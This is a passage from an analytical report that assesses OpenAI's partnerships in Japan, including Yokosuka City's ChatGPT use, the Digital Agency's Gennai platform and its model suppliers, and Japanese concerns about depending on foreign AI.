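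Hitachi reached similar agreements with OpenAI and two of its competitors within a month, and it can give the work to whichever does it best. It announced a strategic partnership with Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, on 19 May, and its central cybersecurity team is also working with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, according to its announcement on joining Anthropic's security programme, Project Glasswing (Hitachi, 2026). On 10 June, a week before the OpenAI agreement, Hitachi expanded its alliance with Google Cloud. Like the OpenAI agreement, that alliance covers engineers working alongside customers and defence against AI-driven attacks (Hitachi, 2026).

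## Working with government and researchers

Much of what OpenAI promised Japan's government and researchers in April 2024 was worded so loosely that the company could hardly break it. OpenAI said it would develop "safe AI tools" with them but didn't define the term. It also offered to explore how AI could help with rural depopulation and labour shortages, which a single pilot project would satisfy. Outsiders can at least check whether OpenAI found partners in government and research, and whether it joined the government's discussions on AI rules. Two weeks before the office opened, The Asia Business Daily, citing Nikkei, had reported that OpenAI planned to join those discussions.

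### Yokosuka and the 80% figure

OpenAI's main example of public-sector use at the opening was Yokosuka, a city of about 364,000 people south of Tokyo. Like the corporate customers OpenAI named that day, the city had started using OpenAI's technology long before the Tokyo office opened. The mayor asked on 29 March 2023 whether the city could use ChatGPT, and all staff had access from 20 April, according to *生成ＡＩ開国の地 横須賀から描くＡＩの未来* by 大島 (2026), who heads the city's digital government office. Yokosuka formally adopted it that June after a one-month trial, the first by any local government in Japan (The Japan Times, 2023).

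Staff at Yokosuka City (横須賀市) use ChatGPT through a chatbot in their messaging tool, which sends their questions to OpenAI over the API. They use it to draft and summarise documents, write Excel formulas and organise ideas, according to the city's case report, *生成 AIを使った行政のアップデートへの挑戦*. To encourage staff to try it, the digital office ran hands-on workshops and contests, and published a monthly newsletter aimed at those in their forties and fifties.

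Yokosuka's motive matches part of OpenAI's promise. The city's population fell by about 10.5% between 2015 and 2026, and it expects to have fewer staff to provide its services. The nearby city of Chigasaki cites interior ministry guidance that local governments may have to manage with half of today's staff by 2040 (茅ヶ崎市, 2026). Yokosuka is therefore a reasonable test of whether AI can ease a labour shortage. It is a much weaker example for rural depopulation, because it is a sizeable city near Tokyo and helping officials write faster does not directly keep people in villages.

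OpenAI wrote that 80% of Yokosuka's city employees had reported increases in productivity. It did not give the number of respondents, the survey date or the question's wording, and it is unclear whether the 80% refers to all staff, to ChatGPT users or only to those who answered. Yokosuka surveyed its staff three times in the first six months and found that a growing number used ChatGPT for drafting, summarising and proofreading, as the city had hoped. The 80% may come from one of those surveys, but this is unconfirmed.

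The missing details could change the figure a good deal. 厚木市 (2023), the city of Atsugi in the same prefecture, reported that 102 employees used ChatGPT in its own trial and 83 answered the questionnaire. If 80% of those 83 (66 people) had reported a gain, the share among all users could be anywhere from 65% to 83%, depending on how many of the 19 who didn't answer had also gained. Atsugi's staff also had to apply for an account in the main part of the trial, so the users were probably keener than average. This is less of a problem for Yokosuka, which gave access to nearly everyone.

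Even if everyone surveyed had answered, the size of the gain would be unknown. Someone who saves five minutes a week and someone who saves five hours each count as one report of higher productivity, and people are not very good at estimating how long a task would have taken without a tool they like. The 80% is fair evidence that staff found ChatGPT useful. To show that the city can run on fewer people, Yokosuka would have to time the same work with and without ChatGPT, or show that departments handled more cases with the same staff.

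By the time the office opened, Yokosuka had also formed a network with 21 local governments, including the Tokyo Metropolitan Government and Kobe, to share what they had learned about using ChatGPT. OpenAI credited Yokosuka with forming the network and did not claim a role in it.

The largest known supply of OpenAI's models to local government also appears to come through other companies. Polimill, which makes an AI service for the public sector called QommonsAI, announced that it would run the service on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, supplied from within Japan through Microsoft's cloud. Polimill said the service reached about 800 municipalities and 300,000 officials, according to AI News' *Polimill's Generative AI "QommonsAI" for Public Sector Adopts Azure OpenAI* (2026). These are the seller's figures, and they probably count the people who can use the service, which may be far more than actually do.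 If they are even roughly right, OpenAI's technology has spread much further in Japanese local government than the Yokosuka example suggests, with no visible role for the Tokyo office.

### The Digital Agency and Gennai

The national government took longer to begin working with OpenAI. The Digital Agency and OpenAI announced their collaboration on 2 October 2025, nearly 18 months after the office opened. The agency would give its staff a tool based on an OpenAI model, and the two were considering developing an application for government work, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Digital Agency to Cooperate with OpenAI* (2025). The Japan Times reported that other agencies could get the jointly developed services once these were secure enough, with wider adoption in fiscal 2026 at the earliest.

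OpenAI's announcement described Gennai as "a new AI tool powered by OpenAI's advanced AI technology", which is hard to reconcile with the agency's own account that its staff built Gennai themselves and had been using it since May 2025. In the first three months, before the collaboration with OpenAI, about 950 of the agency's 1,200 employees used it more than 65,000 times, or roughly once per user per working day, according to the agency (デジタル庁, 2025). These figures are counts of actual use, so they are more reliable than Yokosuka's survey, but neither shows whether the work got faster.

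Gennai is a website where officials choose from more than 40 AI applications. Some are general, such as chat, translation and summarising, and others are specific to government work. One finds earlier government answers to questions in the Diet, Japan's parliament, another researches legislation and writes a report on it, and a third sorts the thousands of public comments that a draft rule can receive. Within limits set by each ministry, officials can also enter some confidential information that they could not put into an outside chatbot. By the end of May 2026, about 100,000 of a planned 180,000 officials had access, according to デジタル庁's *ガバメントAI源内の展開状況* (2026).

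The agency's published lists of models that officials can choose for chat include none from OpenAI. In November 2025, a month after the announcement, the choices were Amazon's Nova Lite and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. In May 2026 they were Nova Lite and three versions of Claude. eWeek's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova* (2026) reported that when the agency prepared to test Japanese models that summer, it planned to compare them with Claude and Nova. The lists don't name the model behind every application, and the agency's staff may have had separate access to an OpenAI tool, but this evidence doesn't show that Gennai runs on OpenAI's technology.

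The choice may have had more to do with how Gennai was built than with any judgement against OpenAI. The agency built the main web application on a free software package from AWS, according to デジタル庁's *政府内における生成AI「源内」の活用について* (2026). AWS, Nagasaki's former employer, was therefore involved before OpenAI, and its cloud offers both Nova and Claude.

The agency could also have used OpenAI's models, which were already available in October 2025 on the Government Cloud, the set of commercial cloud services that the state uses, according to デジタル庁 (2025). Microsoft offered GPT-4o there, and Oracle offered gpt-oss, a pair of OpenAI models that anyone can download and run.

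There is also little sign of the joint application. In May 2026 the agency named the contractors for its 4.4 billion yen programme to develop and spread Gennai. NTT Data had the contract for the underlying system, the telecoms company KDDI was responsible for user support, and another NTT company was developing a tool that drafts answers to questions in the Diet. OpenAI was not among the named contractors, though one project still had no contractor and OpenAI could be working with the agency outside the programme.

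AiSeek's *Japan's Digital Agency to Add OpenAI's Frontier LLM Service to 'Gennai'* (2026), a news summary dated 27 November 2026, probably presents an old decision as new. It reports that the agency had decided to add an OpenAI service to Gennai for its staff, and it mentions possible joint work on applications and plans to extend the Hiroshima AI Process beyond the G7. All of this matches the collaboration of October 2025. In early December 2026, the list of notices on the Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI* had only one entry about OpenAI, dated 2 October 2025, and no entries at all from November 2026. A newer notice from the agency could change this conclusion.

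OpenAI also said in October 2025 that it was seeking certification under ISMAP, the Japanese government's programme for assessing the security of cloud services. Certification would make it easier for ministries to buy directly from OpenAI instead of using its models through Microsoft or another cloud company. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI has obtained certification.

### AI rules

OpenAI's one concrete contribution on AI rules was to take part in a pilot by the G7 and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to monitor the Hiroshima AI Process. This only loosely fits what Nikkei reported in 2024, because the pilot was international, OpenAI did not say whether anyone in Tokyo worked on it, and monitoring comes after the rules are written.

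Japan passed an AI law in May 2025, and working on it would have been an obvious task for a Tokyo policy team. OpenAI did not mention the law when it announced its collaboration with the Digital Agency five months later. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI was not involved, since companies often talk to officials about a bill without publicising it.

### Research and safety

Of the collaborations OpenAI promised, the one with researchers has the least evidence to support it. OpenAI named no university or laboratory when it opened the office. In October 2025 it wrote of "deepening partnerships" with educational institutions, among others, and again named none. Such institutions may only be customers, since a university can buy ChatGPT for its students without doing research with OpenAI.

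Japan's government-run AI Safety Institute would be a natural partner for OpenAI, which promised safe tools. In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi ordered ministers to strengthen the institute, with a target of 200 people, similar to its British counterpart. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI Japan works with the institute or with any Japanese university on research. Any such work would probably depend on staff elsewhere, because OpenAI was advertising no research or safety jobs in Tokyo in October 2026.

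### Dependence on foreign AI

Some Japanese companies worry about becoming reliant on American models. In an MM Research Institute survey of people responsible for cyber defence at companies, 67% were concerned that data could leak abroad or that a foreign government could suddenly restrict the use of its country's models, according to Japan Today's *Most high-performance AI models have been developed in the United States*. The figure combines the two concerns, so it doesn't show which is more common.

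The government shares the concern about being cut off. In July 2026 the cabinet adopted a plan under which Gennai should not depend too heavily on any one company or model. The Digital Agency calls this "AI sovereignty", meaning that Japan should be able to make its own choices, replace one product with another and keep working if a supplier withdraws. From fiscal 2027 the agency plans to develop a system that chooses between Japanese and foreign models for each task and can switch when a provider fails. It has also signed contracts with five Japanese companies to try out their models. These include NTT Data, which resells OpenAI's products, and SoftBank, OpenAI's partner in SB OAI Japan, so OpenAI's closest allies in Japan are also competing with it for government work.

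OpenAI can still compete, since the agency's stated principle is to choose models on performance, wherever they come from. But a place in Gennai is worth less to any supplier if the agency has designed the system so that suppliers can be replaced.

Keeping data in Japan addresses some of the concern about leaks. Through Microsoft, both the Government Cloud and Polimill can use OpenAI's models without sending data abroad. But an American company is still subject to American law when it stores data in Japan, so the Digital Agency also relies on contracts under Japanese law and on encryption with tightly controlled keys. For Gennai, it adds a contractual ban on training with officials' inputs or the models' answers.

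Local storage would not help if the US government restricted the models themselves. Tasuku Kashiwamura, a researcher at the Daiichi Life Research Institute, recommends that Japan prepare for this by using open-source models, among other measures. OpenAI's gpt-oss partly meets this need, because OpenAI can't switch off a copy that someone has downloaded and runs on their own machines. However, OpenAI does not release its strongest models in this form. ISMAP certification, the step OpenAI offered the government in October 2025, concerns security and would not keep a model available.
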